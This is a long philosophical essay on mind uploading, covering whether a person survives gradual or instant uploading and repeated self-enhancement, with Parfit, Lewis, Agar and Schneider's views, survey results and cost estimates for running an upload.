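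Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, and Joseph Corabi agree that the two methods face the same problems, but they are pessimistic about both. They find it hard to see how a person could get from a brain to a computer, because ordinary things move through the space in between, while an uploaded person would have to vanish from one place and appear in another. They call this motion "oddly discontinuous". Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location and so don't have to travel. That answers the objection only for people who already think of a mind as something like a pattern, since the objection still applies if a person is a physical object.

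Many people prefer gradual uploading because it might never interrupt consciousness. In the version that Chalmers thinks makes the best case, the person stays awake and has a single stream of consciousness throughout, which he considers extremely strong evidence that the person survives. However, an unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival, because people wake up from general anaesthesia and even from deep-cooling surgery that stops measurable electrical activity in the brain. If gradual uploading is safer, the reason is probably something that patients keep even under anaesthetic, such as their brains.

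Weber defends gradual uploading by arguing that whether something is the same object depends on its history as well as its present state. If a garage replaces your car's parts one by one, you still have your old car, but if it scraps the car and builds the same model from new parts, you have a new one. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. New parts can join an object if enough old parts are still there and working, and after a while the new parts count as old. If every part is replaced at once, there are no old parts for the new ones to join.

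Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, then after ten units 97% of the parts count as old. At five parts per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. The model reduces to a simple formula for a steady replacement process:

share of old parts = 1 − k/T

Here k is the time a new part takes to become an old one, and T is the length of the whole procedure, which must be at least k. If a chip took one minute to become part of a brain, a day-long procedure would keep the share above 99.9%, but a one-minute procedure would reduce it to zero.

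So speed can matter without being arbitrary in the way Wiley and Koene complain about. But nobody knows what k would be for a brain, or even what would settle the question. If a chip becomes part of the brain after exchanging a few signals with its neighbours, k might be a tenth of a second, and an upload that took one minute would be nearly as safe as one that took a year. Weber also accepts that there may be borderline speeds at which it is indeterminate whether the patient survives. This is hard to imagine from the patient's point of view, but Weber thinks the difficulty comes more from the limits of imagination than from the nature of survival.

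I think Weber shows that it is reasonable to prefer gradual uploading, which is all the paper sets out to do. It is harder to show that the preference is correct. Whether a rebuilt ship or car is the same one may be partly up to us, as both Chalmers and Hauskeller suggest, but few people think that about their own survival. Anyone who accepts the wide psychological view can also agree with everything Weber says about cars but deny that a person needs to keep the same hardware.

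### Agar's wager

Someone offered uploading would have to decide before philosophers agree about it. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading: Just Say No!* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that they should refuse even if they think it would probably work. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible gain is much greater than the possible loss. Agar mainly worried that an upload might not be conscious, but the same reasoning applies if it would be conscious and might be a different person.

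Let p be the chance that the patient survives as the upload, U the value to them of life as an upload, and B the value of staying biological. If failure is worth nothing, uploading is the better bet only when

p > B/U

For someone who expects 40 more good years in their body and 400 as an upload, and who values all the years equally, uploading is the better choice only if p is more than 10%. Agar argues that B would be higher, because a society that can upload people can probably also keep them healthy for a very long time. If biological life offered 300 more years, p would have to be more than 75%, and few people who have read the arguments above could be that confident.

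Supporters of uploading can reply that U is much larger than this. Walker mentions new senses, vastly greater intelligence, and backup copies that would make accidents a minor inconvenience. Whether these benefits are worth a serious risk of death depends on what a person wants, and on whether that person would still exist to enjoy them after so many changes. A healthy person could also postpone the decision.

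Agar's wager doesn't help someone who is already dying, because B is close to zero and almost any chance of survival is enough to justify uploading. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, reaches this conclusion even though he has no idea whether the upload would be him: "it's not like you've got something to lose". But if the upload would be him, he could lose a peaceful death and wake up on a computer whose owner mistreats him. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, point out that this risk is more alarming for people who think they would survive.

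### Survival without identity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that it is a mistake to equate waking up as somebody else with being dead, as the wager does. Suppose surgeons moved one hemisphere of your brain into a new body, with your memories and character intact, and destroyed the other. You would probably say you had survived. Now suppose they transplanted both hemispheres, each into a different body. You can't be both people, for the same reason that Dave can't be both BioDave and DigiDave. But your relation to each of them is just as good as it was when there was only one, so it would be odd to count the double transplant as death.

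Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. A person can have this relation to more than one successor. He also thought that once someone knows all the facts about the brains, bodies and mental links involved, there is no further fact to learn by asking, "But will it really be me?"

On Parfit's view, someone deciding whether to upload could stop worrying about whether the technicians destroy the old brain before or after the upload starts, and worry instead about how much of their memory and character the scan captures. In one of his examples, a scanner sends a healthy duplicate of a traveller to Mars but damages the heart of the original, who has only days to live. Parfit thought the traveller should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival. Most people would find it little comfort,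 and Parfit admitted that he still had some doubts about the scanner case.

People are more willing to accept a duplicate when the alternative is bad enough. Walker asks what you would do if you were certain to have a massive stroke tonight that would destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens can make a perfect duplicate of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Most of the people Walker informally asked chose the duplicate. In his other informal survey, of students and friends, most would not use a scanner just to save three weeks of space travel. The preference for the duplicate fits Parfit's view that memory and character matter more than having the same body. It also fits the simpler explanation that people were thinking of their families, although Walker tries to rule this out by stipulating that the choice is entirely selfish.

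Gäb agrees with Parfit that personal identity isn't what matters, but disagrees with him about what does. Gäb cares about whether any future experiences will be his. He imagines a device that replaces all your thoughts with his, so that you see the flower he sees and feel exactly as he does. There would still be two experiences, one of them yours. Gäb calls this bare point of view the minimal self and says nobody knows what it depends on, so nobody can say whether it would survive an upload.

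Many people share this worry, and relation R does not seem to answer it, but it is hard to see what could. Gäb admits that he doesn't know how his minimal self persists overnight, only that it does. An upload would be just as confident that its minimal self had survived the scan, also without knowing how.

Parfit's view also leaves practical problems. If BioDave and DigiDave both have what matters, it isn't obvious which of them owns the house. McKenzie and colleagues report that supporters of uploading also disagree about deletion. Some regard every branch as a new person as soon as it exists, so deleting it would be killing someone, while others think deletion could be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

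Courts would have to settle some of these questions before philosophers agree on the answers. Walker imagines a murderer who steps into a duplicating machine that destroys the original body. If the law treated the duplicate as a new person, courts would have to let him go, because he didn't exist at the time of the crime. Other criminals could then escape punishment the same way. So the law might well treat an upload as the same person in order to assign responsibility, but that wouldn't show that the original person had survived.

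### What people believe

The online index PhilPapers surveyed philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 it invited completed the survey. One optional question was whether a person survives mind uploading, which PhilPapers' *Survey questions* described as "brain replaced by digital emulation". Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival.

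The uploading question didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual or instant, and some of those who chose death may have thought an upload couldn't be conscious. A question about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter mostly avoids the issue of consciousness, since the result is a biological human being. Answers to that question were much more evenly split, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Doubts about digital consciousness may explain part of the difference, though fewer people answered the uploading question.

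Philosophers' theories of personal identity only partly predict their answers. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view said that a teletransporter user survives, while 22% said the user dies. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12% said the user survives and 70% said the user dies.

People who work on brain preservation are much more optimistic. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to fill in a questionnaire, and 22 did. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, five (23%) at least leaned against it, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny, and most of the respondents have spent years in a field that depends on some form of revival being possible. In another survey, only about half of cryonicists (people who hope to be frozen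 after death and revived later) thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

Research on the general public has mostly asked whether uploading is morally acceptable, not whether the upload would be the same person. Kaj_Sotala (2018), in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, quotes the results of four studies by Michael Laakasuo and others, with 952 participants. People who cared strongly about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn uploading. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* reports that people with more exposure to science fiction were more positive about it. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues' *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) notes that fear of death is also associated with approval.

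In the 2018 studies, people who condemned suicide tended to be more accepting of uploading. They would probably have been less accepting if they saw uploading as a way of killing oneself, as Pigliucci does, so many of them presumably assumed that the person survives. The studies didn't include a direct question about this.

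## How an upload could enhance itself, and what limits the cycle

Uploading alone would not make anyone smarter. A perfect upload would think at the same speed as the original person, forget names as often and make the same mistakes in mental arithmetic. But its brain would be data, which engineers, or the upload itself, could copy, speed up or edit. Some of these operations require no knowledge of how the brain works, while others require far more than anyone has.

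### Speed, copies and backups

The least intrusive change is to run the same program faster. The upload has the same thoughts in the same order, and the outside world seems to slow down. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) notes that a mind running 10% faster gets more than an extra month of thinking each year. Engineers don't need to understand the brain to speed up an upload, but they need a fast enough computer, and the upload's virtual body has to speed up too. Conversation with biological people would become tedious, because a friend's ten-second pause would seem to last fifty seconds to an upload running at five times normal speed.

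Copying an upload is, in principle, like copying any other file. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) forecasts an economy in which uploads do most of the work and most uploads are short-lived copies. A typical copy spends perhaps an hour on a task and then shuts down or retires. This gives a person a workforce, but no copy is more intelligent than the original, and what one copy learns isn't passed on to the others. But copying allows a crude kind of self-improvement. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that an upload could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different way of learning a skill, and then make further copies of the most successful one, without needing to know why it succeeded.

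An upload can save itself by making a copy and not running it. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to do this at least every five minutes of their own time. At 2 petabytes a save, an upload running at normal speed would produce nearly 600 petabytes a day, though saving only what had changed would take much less. A saved copy lets an upload undo a bad experiment, and it can also replace rest. Sotala describes uploads that save themselves while fresh and keen, work until they tire, and then start again from the saved version, forgetting everything they learned in between. Over longer periods, Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that after a few centuries of experience an upload could no longer compete with younger ones. Returning to an old backup would restore its flexibility but erase the experience it had gained since.

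### Memory, senses and mood

The simplest way to add memory is to give the upload a searchable archive, which would offer little more than a phone does, except that the upload couldn't lose it. Expanding working memory, the amount a mind can hold at once, is harder. Sotala suggests that extra computing power might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh more considerations together, and points out that brain size correlates with intelligence in rats and humans. But those brains learned to use their size as they grew. To enlarge an adult's working memory, engineers would first have to know how the brain holds an item in mind and how its other regions access that item.

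There is better evidence that a brain can take on new senses. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes experiments in which surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, and the area came to represent what the animals saw. Mice, which normally see two primary colours, gained a third when researchers gave them a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment. Human adults can learn to see, in a limited way, through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. So engineers might only need to feed a new signal into a suitable region of the emulated brain, which would adapt to it if the emulation's plasticity works properly.

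A sense for abstract things would need much more design. Sotala discusses Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a brain region for perceiving computer code. A blue cup looks blue in both yellow and red light because the visual system picks out what stays the same. Similarly, the codic cortex would make two differently written programs look alike if they did the same calculation. Engineers would have to work out which features of code the region should pick out.

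An upload could adjust its mood or attention by changing how strongly certain receptors respond, as a drug does. It could confine the change to one part of the brain and end it at once, without waiting for a pill to wear off. The emulation would have to include the receptors and the chemicals that act on them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current models still leave these out. The upload would also need to know what each change does, and pharmacology offers a starting point.

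Hanson expects early uploads to get little further than this. He assumes the brain will remain too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully, beyond "a limited set of tweaks". His scenario eventually allows for about a thousand useful tweaks, and its uploads are still recognisably human.

### New tissue, AI components and other minds

Emulated neurons are easy to add to a brain region but hard to connect usefully, because the existing neurons have adjusted to one another over a lifetime. Sotala and Valpola are fairly optimistic because they think that nearly all of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs variations of one basic algorithm, and that its areas differ mainly because they have learned different things. If so, engineers could add blank cortex and let it learn. They would need to know the algorithm, including its rules for changing synapses, and how to keep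 the new tissue from disrupting the old while it learned.

An upload might do better to attach existing software. When it multiplies two numbers, its computer emulates a vast number of neurons, which is slow and unreliable, whereas an ordinary processor can multiply them almost instantly. Engineers could connect a calculator instead, but they would need to detect that the upload wants to multiply, read the two numbers from its neural activity, and return the answer in a form the rest of the brain can use. An AI model that helped with planning or judgement would need the same kind of connection, but for much messier information.

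Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would work with the brain as closely as its two halves work with each other. They base this on a theory of attention in which brain areas compete over what to represent, and support from neighbouring areas helps decide the outcome. An exocortex would have to take part in this competition, so that it and the brain could influence each other. At first, neither could interpret the other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect learning to take at least days and more likely months or years, about as long as recovery from a brain injury. Someone who didn't want to wait could still use AI through a screen, as people do now.

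Joining two minds is the most drastic operation. Between 200 and 250 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, the result can look like two minds with separate knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose doing the reverse by connecting two people's brains. They estimate this would take at least millions of connections, whereas a cochlear implant has about 20 electrodes. For uploads running on the same computer, adding a connection only requires editing data, and Sotala and Valpola call the task "a more straightforward computer science problem".

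That seems too optimistic, because software doesn't show which of Albert's neurons should connect to which of Bob's. Each brain would still have to learn the other's signals. Two copies of one person would find this easier, since their brains would match at first, but they would also have less to tell each other. The best reason to join would be to combine different kinds of knowledge. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist who notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Joined minds would also gain access to each other's secrets, and an enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and have it join a rival group.

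### The argument for a runaway cycle

These operations lead to an endless cycle only if each improvement helps to produce the next. Chalmers's key premise is what he calls a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a mind can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the new mind can design another that is 10% more intelligent again, and enough rounds lead to superintelligence. In self-enhancement, the upload is both the designer and the thing designed.

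Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to this premise. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so even an endless series of rounds would leave the upload only about 21% more intelligent than it started. He finds this unlikely because small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing's success at designing machines doesn't show that he could have improved his own brain.

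Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it leads easily to more intelligent systems, and he acknowledges that brain emulation isn't obviously extendible. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same person, so the ideas for improving that person have to come from somewhere else.

A simple model shows what the cycle depends on. Suppose each round of improvement multiplies the upload's research speed by r, and makes the next improvement d times as much work to find. If the first round takes T₀ years and counts as round 0, then

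length of round n = T₀(d/r)ⁿ

If d is smaller than r, each round is shorter than the last, and an endless series of rounds takes only T₀/(1 − d/r) years. If d is at least r, the total time has no limit. With T₀ = 2, r = 2 and d = 1, the endless series takes four years, which is the "speed explosion" that Chalmers takes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. The table uses T₀ = 2 and a more modest r of 1.5, and covers the twelve rounds needed to multiply research speed by at least 100.

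| Difficulty factor d | Length of twelfth round | First twelve rounds | Endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days | just under 6 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 9 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 24 years | no limit |
| 1.8 | 15 years | 79 years | no limit |

Even if every round takes two years, research speed grows about 130-fold in 24 years, so the cycle could change an upload enormously without ever becoming a runaway process.

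Nobody has measured d or r for a mind. Software sometimes improves for a long time. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000 and better hardware for a factor of 1,000. But programmers wrote those algorithms and could read them. If human intelligence is a collection of special tricks rather than the result of a few general principles, each trick may need its own research programme, and d could be high.

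The model also treats r and d as constant, although both would probably change from round to round. It lets the length of a round shrink towards zero, although no real round can be shorter than its experiments. It also assumes that the upload does its own research. In the chain of steps, a friendly and very capable AI exists before the first upload, so the AI could design the improvements. An upload could then be enhanced quickly even if it never became any better at research.

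### What it costs to run an upload

The figure of $40,000 an hour for running an upload comes from detailed estimates made in 2026. It assumes 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, each costing $2 an hour. The chip count is the central case in a range from 10,000 to 40,000.

Most of the chips are needed for their memory. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take 400,000 to a million chips, but well over 99% of those updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, it has far less to calculate, and the main problem becomes storing the brain's current state. That state, including the quantities needed for plasticity, takes up about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the whole brain needs roughly 40,000 of them. The central figure of 20,000 assumes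 that engineers can also delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the upload, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain model.

By the same estimates, the upload could run at up to about five times human speed. The program advances the brain in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step and exchange signals before they start the next. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves nine for communication. At ten times, they have 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the updates.

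These figures are uncertain because nobody has published a test of this kind of program on so many chips. The Fudan simulation used simpler neurons and still ran far slower than a real brain, so even running in real time would be a large advance.

Better engineering could remove some of these limits. Chips newer than the H100 already have more memory, so an upload should need fewer of them. But with fewer chips, each must update more neurons, so the upload slows down unless the new chips also calculate faster. Simpler neuron models would increase speed the most, since modeling a neuron with a single voltage takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to model it as multiple compartments. It is still unknown whether the simpler models are good enough for emulation.

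Communication is harder to speed up. For an upload running a thousand times faster than a person, each step of the simulation would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres. Signals can take several milliseconds to cross a real brain, so chips that handle distant regions wouldn't have to exchange data at every step. The computer would still have to be very compact, and probably built for the purpose.

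Earlier writers assumed uploads would run much faster. Karnofsky mentions uploads running thousands or millions of times faster than people. Hanson treats a thousandfold speedup as typical and expects cost to rise in proportion to speed over a very wide range. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* argues that this proportional rule breaks down for very slow uploads, because a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one. If the 2026 estimates are right, memory is already the main cost at normal speed. Slowing an upload down would then save little unless engineers moved its data to cheaper storage, while speeding it up to the limit would cut the price of an hour of its thought to about $8,000.

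### Why brains may be hard to improve

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that evolution shaped each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are. Enlarging the frontal cortex would therefore put all the neighbouring regions in conditions they never evolved to handle. On this view, making a person a hundred times as intelligent would require a new design rather than a scaled-up version of the old one.

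Small chemical changes to the brain have noticeable effects. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sedatives such as Valium interfere with forming new memories. Researchers have linked a single amino acid difference in the enzyme COMT to differences in how people think. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change than any of these. Yet people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so the main danger may be that an upload keeps working but gradually becomes odd.

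*Algernon's Law* argues that if a simple mutation could greatly increase intelligence, evolution would probably have kept it, so any that exist must have side effects that outweigh the benefit. But side effects that mattered in evolution may not matter to an upload. A change that made the brain burn twice as much energy could have starved an ancestor but would barely affect an upload. An upload might also accept being worse at most things in return for being exceptional at one.

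Chalmers considers whether small steps could lead to a point where every further small step makes the mind worse. He answers that designers can try a great many directions, and can also jump to a quite different design. Jumping works well for AI, because its makers can scrap one system and build another. An upload can't jump so freely, because if the new design has little in common with its old brain, it may have built a successor instead of improving itself.

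The best reply to Yudkowsky is that uploads can use trial and error in a way patients can't. Sotala suggests that an upload could create thousands or even millions of modified copies, test them over long periods, and keep only the changes that help. Creating and deleting such copies raises ethical questions, and running a thousand of them for one day would cost $960 million at the central estimate. It would also take 20 million chips, about half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 by one forecast.

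Long tests are slow and expensive even with a single copy. Giving it a year of experience at five times human speed would take 73 days and cost about $70 million. If every round of enhancement ended with such a test, the twelfth round in the top row of the table would take 81 days instead of 8, and no later round could take less than 73. A shorter test would be cheaper but could miss a slow change in temperament, and restoring a backup helps only if somebody notices that something has gone wrong.

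### Why uploads would adopt AI components

Hanson's forecast of an upload economy assumes that when uploads arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. By late 2026 that looked very unlikely. Uploads would probably enter a world full of cheaper and more capable artificial minds. Even at $8,000 for an hour of thought, an upload would cost 40 times as much as a senior professional. The 20,000 chips it runs on could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

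An upload that had to support itself financially would therefore look for parts of its brain that it could replace with cheaper software. The cerebellum is an obvious candidate because it holds most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it don't report being any less conscious. Replacing it with a program that controlled the virtual body would cut the neurons on each chip by 80%, which might allow the upload to run at ten times human speed if communication were fast enough. It would save a smaller share of memory, because most cerebellar neurons have few synapses. After that, the upload might replace its early visual processing, then its arithmetic, and then perhaps the way it searches its memory.

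An upload that replaced parts of itself with AI components would also have to keep upgrading them. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) warns of an "enhanced rat race" among people, in which each newly enhanced group soon loses out to the next group, which has better technology. AI components would make this worse for uploads, since developers can improve a component without waiting for anyone to understand the brain. An upload that relied only on its emulated neurons would fall further behind with each new release.

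Copying strengthens the pressure to enhance. Sotala and Valpola point out that if one upload is a tenth of a percent better at a job than its nearest rival and doesn't mind being copied, employers could fill the whole profession with its copies. The same would happen if the advantage came from an AI component that other uploads had refused. Before long most uploads would have the component, even if few of the people who first uploaded had wanted it.

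This argument applies only to uploads that must compete for computing power. Some could live on savings or a public allowance, and a friendly AI could provide for all of them, much as everyone gets a share of the Solar System in Yudkowsky's sketch. Those uploads could remain slow, expensive and entirely emulated as long as someone paid for the chips.

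## Whether a person survives a long series of enhancements

Each enhancement might be easy to survive. An upload gets a better memory for faces, or replaces its cerebellum with a program that needs less computing power, and the next morning it still remembers yesterday, recognises its friends and carries on with its plans. After a hundred such changes, though, it may have almost nothing in common with the person whose brain was scanned. Even if that person survived the scan and every mind in the series is conscious, it isn't obvious that the last mind is the same person as the first.

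### How connections run out

Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity makes little difference to a single accurate scan, but it matters a great deal for a long series of enhancements. Connectedness comes in degrees. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that a person today might have several thousand direct connections to the same person yesterday. Over twenty years the number is far smaller. Continuity requires only a chain of strong, overlapping links. Parfit counts a link as strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly everyone's actual life.

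Suppose each enhancement keeps a share k of whatever original connections are left. After n enhancements,

share remaining = kⁿ

| Kept at each step | Steps until less than half remains | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 4 | practically nothing |

Every step in the table keeps well over half of the connections, so the chain never breaks. If personal identity consists in an unbroken chain, and nobody makes a second copy along the way, the last mind is the same person as the first in every row. That person could survive forever while losing everything that made them recognisable. Large losses might not take many steps. In the earlier model, twelve rounds of enhancement multiplied an upload's research speed by more than 100. Those rounds would leave 54% of its original connections if each kept 95%, and 28% if each kept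 90%.

Parfit's threshold applies to each day, so whether an upload survives can depend on how quickly it changes. An upload that made 100 changes over 100 days, each preserving 95% of its connections, would still be the same person. If it made them all in one afternoon, only 0.6% of its connections would hold over that day and the chain would break, though the final mind might be almost the same in both cases. It could make at most thirteen such changes in a day without breaking the chain. It also isn't clear whether to count calendar days or days as the upload experiences them, since an upload running at five times human speed lives through five days in one. Parfit thought nobody could plausibly say exactly how much connectedness is enough, and this result would not have troubled him, because he didn't think identity was what mattered.

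The formula also assumes that enhancements destroy connections indiscriminately, but an upload could protect some of them. If it preserved a fifth of its original connections, at least a fifth would remain however much it changed the rest. Enhancement could even add connections. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, point out that devices that recover forgotten memories might strengthen the links between a person's past and present. An upload with a good enough memory might remember more about its tenth birthday after a hundred enhancements than it did at forty. But memory is only one kind of connection, and the upload could recall every detail of that birthday without keeping any of the beliefs, desires or character traits the person had at forty.

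### Methuselah

The philosopher David Lewis didn't think an unbroken chain was enough for survival. In his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity", he imagined that Methuselah, who lives to 969 in the Bible, forgets old experiences as new ones crowd them out. At 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20. By 220 he has lost nearly all the opinions and character he had at 90. To make the case precise, Lewis supposed that two moments in Methuselah's life belong to the same person only if they are no more than 137 years apart.

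*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that because Lewis required some direct connection, Methuselah's one body is shared by many overlapping people. Every stretch of 137 years is a person, so on Methuselah's 300th birthday one person ends, another begins, and countless others are somewhere in between.

Harold Noonan's *Personal Identity* shows why the overlap is hard to avoid. Suppose some single person exists in both of any two successive years, but nobody exists in both the first year and the last. Whoever exists in the first year must stop existing at some point, say after year 500. Someone also exists in both year 500 and year 501, and it can't be the person who stopped existing after year 500. So in year 500 there were two people in the same place, thinking the same thoughts.

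The same applies to an upload that keeps 95% of its connections at each step. If two versions are the same person only when the later one keeps at least half of the earlier one's connections, each person is a run of 14 successive versions. Version 50 then belongs to 14 different people, the first beginning at version 37 and the last ending at version 63.

Lewis thought of a person as a series of brief stages, much as a train is a series of carriages, and saw no reason why two people couldn't share some stages. The comparison only partly supports his view. A long train is still one train even though its first and last carriages aren't coupled to each other, and a defender of continuity would say that Methuselah is likewise one person, even though his first and last stages aren't directly connected.

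Overlap also makes it unclear what someone wants when they want to survive. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, raised this problem about a person who divides in two. If two people share a body until the division and one dies soon afterwards, the survivor seems to be the wrong person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that people who share a thought can't use it to wish for different things. They can want at least one of them to survive, or all of them. The first wish can come true for version 50, but the second can't, because one of its 14 people ends with it. Lewis thought the first wish was close enough to what people ordinarily want. But if that wish is enough, it is hard to see what the person who ends has lost, or why anyone should count the people at all.

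### From you to Greta Garbo

Parfit suspected that in some cases the question of whether a person survives has no answer. His example is the Combined Spectrum, a range of imaginary operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing to you. In the second, they replace a few of your cells with different ones, so that you lose a few memories, gain a few of Greta Garbo's, and start to enjoy acting. Each later operation replaces more cells. In the last, they destroy your brain and body and build an exact replica of Garbo at 30 out of new matter.

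The person who wakes up after the first operation is still you, but the person who wakes up after the last is someone else. If there is a sharp line between them, then at some point a few cells and one small change of character make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover where. At some point the patient would start to deny being you, but Parfit sees no reason to trust the patient's opinion. He finds it easier to believe that in the middle of the range, "Will that be me?" is an empty question. He compares the patient to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name, the same rules and some of the same members. If the rules don't cover this case, there is no hidden fact about whether it is the same club.

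The surgeons' operations are alternatives, each performed on the same original patient, whereas an upload would go through its enhancements one after another. A believer in continuity can therefore say that the upload survives a hundred small changes, but can't say that you survive as Garbo. An upload considering one huge change is in the same position as Parfit's patient. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that you would survive the loss of all your memories and character as long as your brain stayed alive, but an upload's hardware wouldn't settle whether it survived, because its program could move to new chips overnight.

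Many people can't accept that survival might be indeterminate. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) illustrates the objection with a patient who wakes up in a white room. If it were indeterminate whether you are that patient, it would be indeterminate whether you see the room, and that seems impossible. Parfit acknowledged that if someone is going to be in agony, it is very hard to believe that there may be no answer to whether it will be you. But he replied that a definite answer in every case would require something all-or-nothing that exists apart from the brain and its experiences, such as a soul, and he knew of no good evidence for one.

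Even without knowing whether it would survive, an upload can decide how much to care about its future. In his reply to Lewis, Parfit argued that what matters in survival comes in degrees, so it need not be irrational to care less about a future in which fewer of your present hopes, loves and ideals survive. An upload could then look forward to the next enhancement as its own future and think of the hundredth mind more as a descendant. I find this more believable than the claim that the upload is 14 people, although it gives little comfort to an upload that wants to know whether to be afraid.

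### Which changes a pattern survives

Susan Schneider thinks this is a serious problem for people who hope to merge with AI. They usually think of a person as a pattern, something like a program that can run on different hardware, a view she calls patternism in *Artificial You* (2019). Patternists have a simple account of uploading, because an accurate copy preserves the pattern. But enhancement is meant to change the pattern. If a pattern couldn't survive any change, people would die whenever they learned a new word, and if it could survive every change, turning into Garbo would be harmless. Patternists therefore have to say how much change a pattern can survive, and why.

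Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells Human Calculator, which gives customers the mathematical abilities of a savant, and Zen Garden, which gives them the mental states of a Zen master. The shop may soon sell Merge, a series of enhancements that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider argue that customers should first find out which of their properties are essential, so that they couldn't lose them and still exist. Knowingly giving up an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide". A customer who bought Merge to become superintelligent might cease to exist, and the superintelligent being that resulted would be someone else.

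They also object to comparing people to software. A program is abstract, like an equation, and doesn't exist at any particular time or place, whereas people do things and time passes for them. A patternist can reply that a person is a running program, not the text of one. That answers the objection but doesn't solve the original problem, since engineers can edit a running program too.

Schneider's argument shows that patternists don't know which enhancements they would survive, not that they would die. Nobody can say exactly which changes a person survives between the ages of 10 and 50 either, and that is no reason to think that the 10-year-old no longer exists at 50. But ordinary life never changes anyone as much as a hundred enhancements might, so it offers little guidance about how much enhancement a person could survive. Parfit would add that there may be no fact about which enhancements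 a person survives.

Because philosophers disagree, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the debate over personal identity, much as many American hospitals require a meeting with a counsellor before a genetic test. They also advise people to add AI to a healthy brain rather than replace any of it. An upload has already lost its biological brain, but it could follow similar advice by attaching a calculator and leaving its emulated neurons alone. This would be expensive for an upload that had to support itself financially, because the savings come from deleting neurons.

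### Losing interest in your own life

Nicholas Agar, who proposed the wager against uploading, has a separate objection to extreme enhancement that would apply even if the person were sure to survive. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he calls an enhancement radical if it raises important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. He argues that the value of an experience depends partly on what kind of being has it, so something that human beings are right to treasure might be worth little to a being with far greater abilities.

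Suppose someone's favourite part of the week is playing chess with an old friend. If an enhancement lets them see the best move in every position at a glance, the game becomes about as interesting as noughts and crosses. They could let the friend win, but that isn't what they enjoyed. The friend's conversation might also come to bore them, and so might the novels they both love.

People care about particular things, and an equally satisfying replacement doesn't make up for losing them. A parent would not willingly swap their love for their children for an equally strong love of astronomy, even if the astronomy was certain to make them happy. An enhanced person may likewise lose what they cared about, even if they find new and perhaps better things to value. In a long series of enhancements, this loss could happen repeatedly, because each version might outgrow whatever the previous version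 had learned to love.

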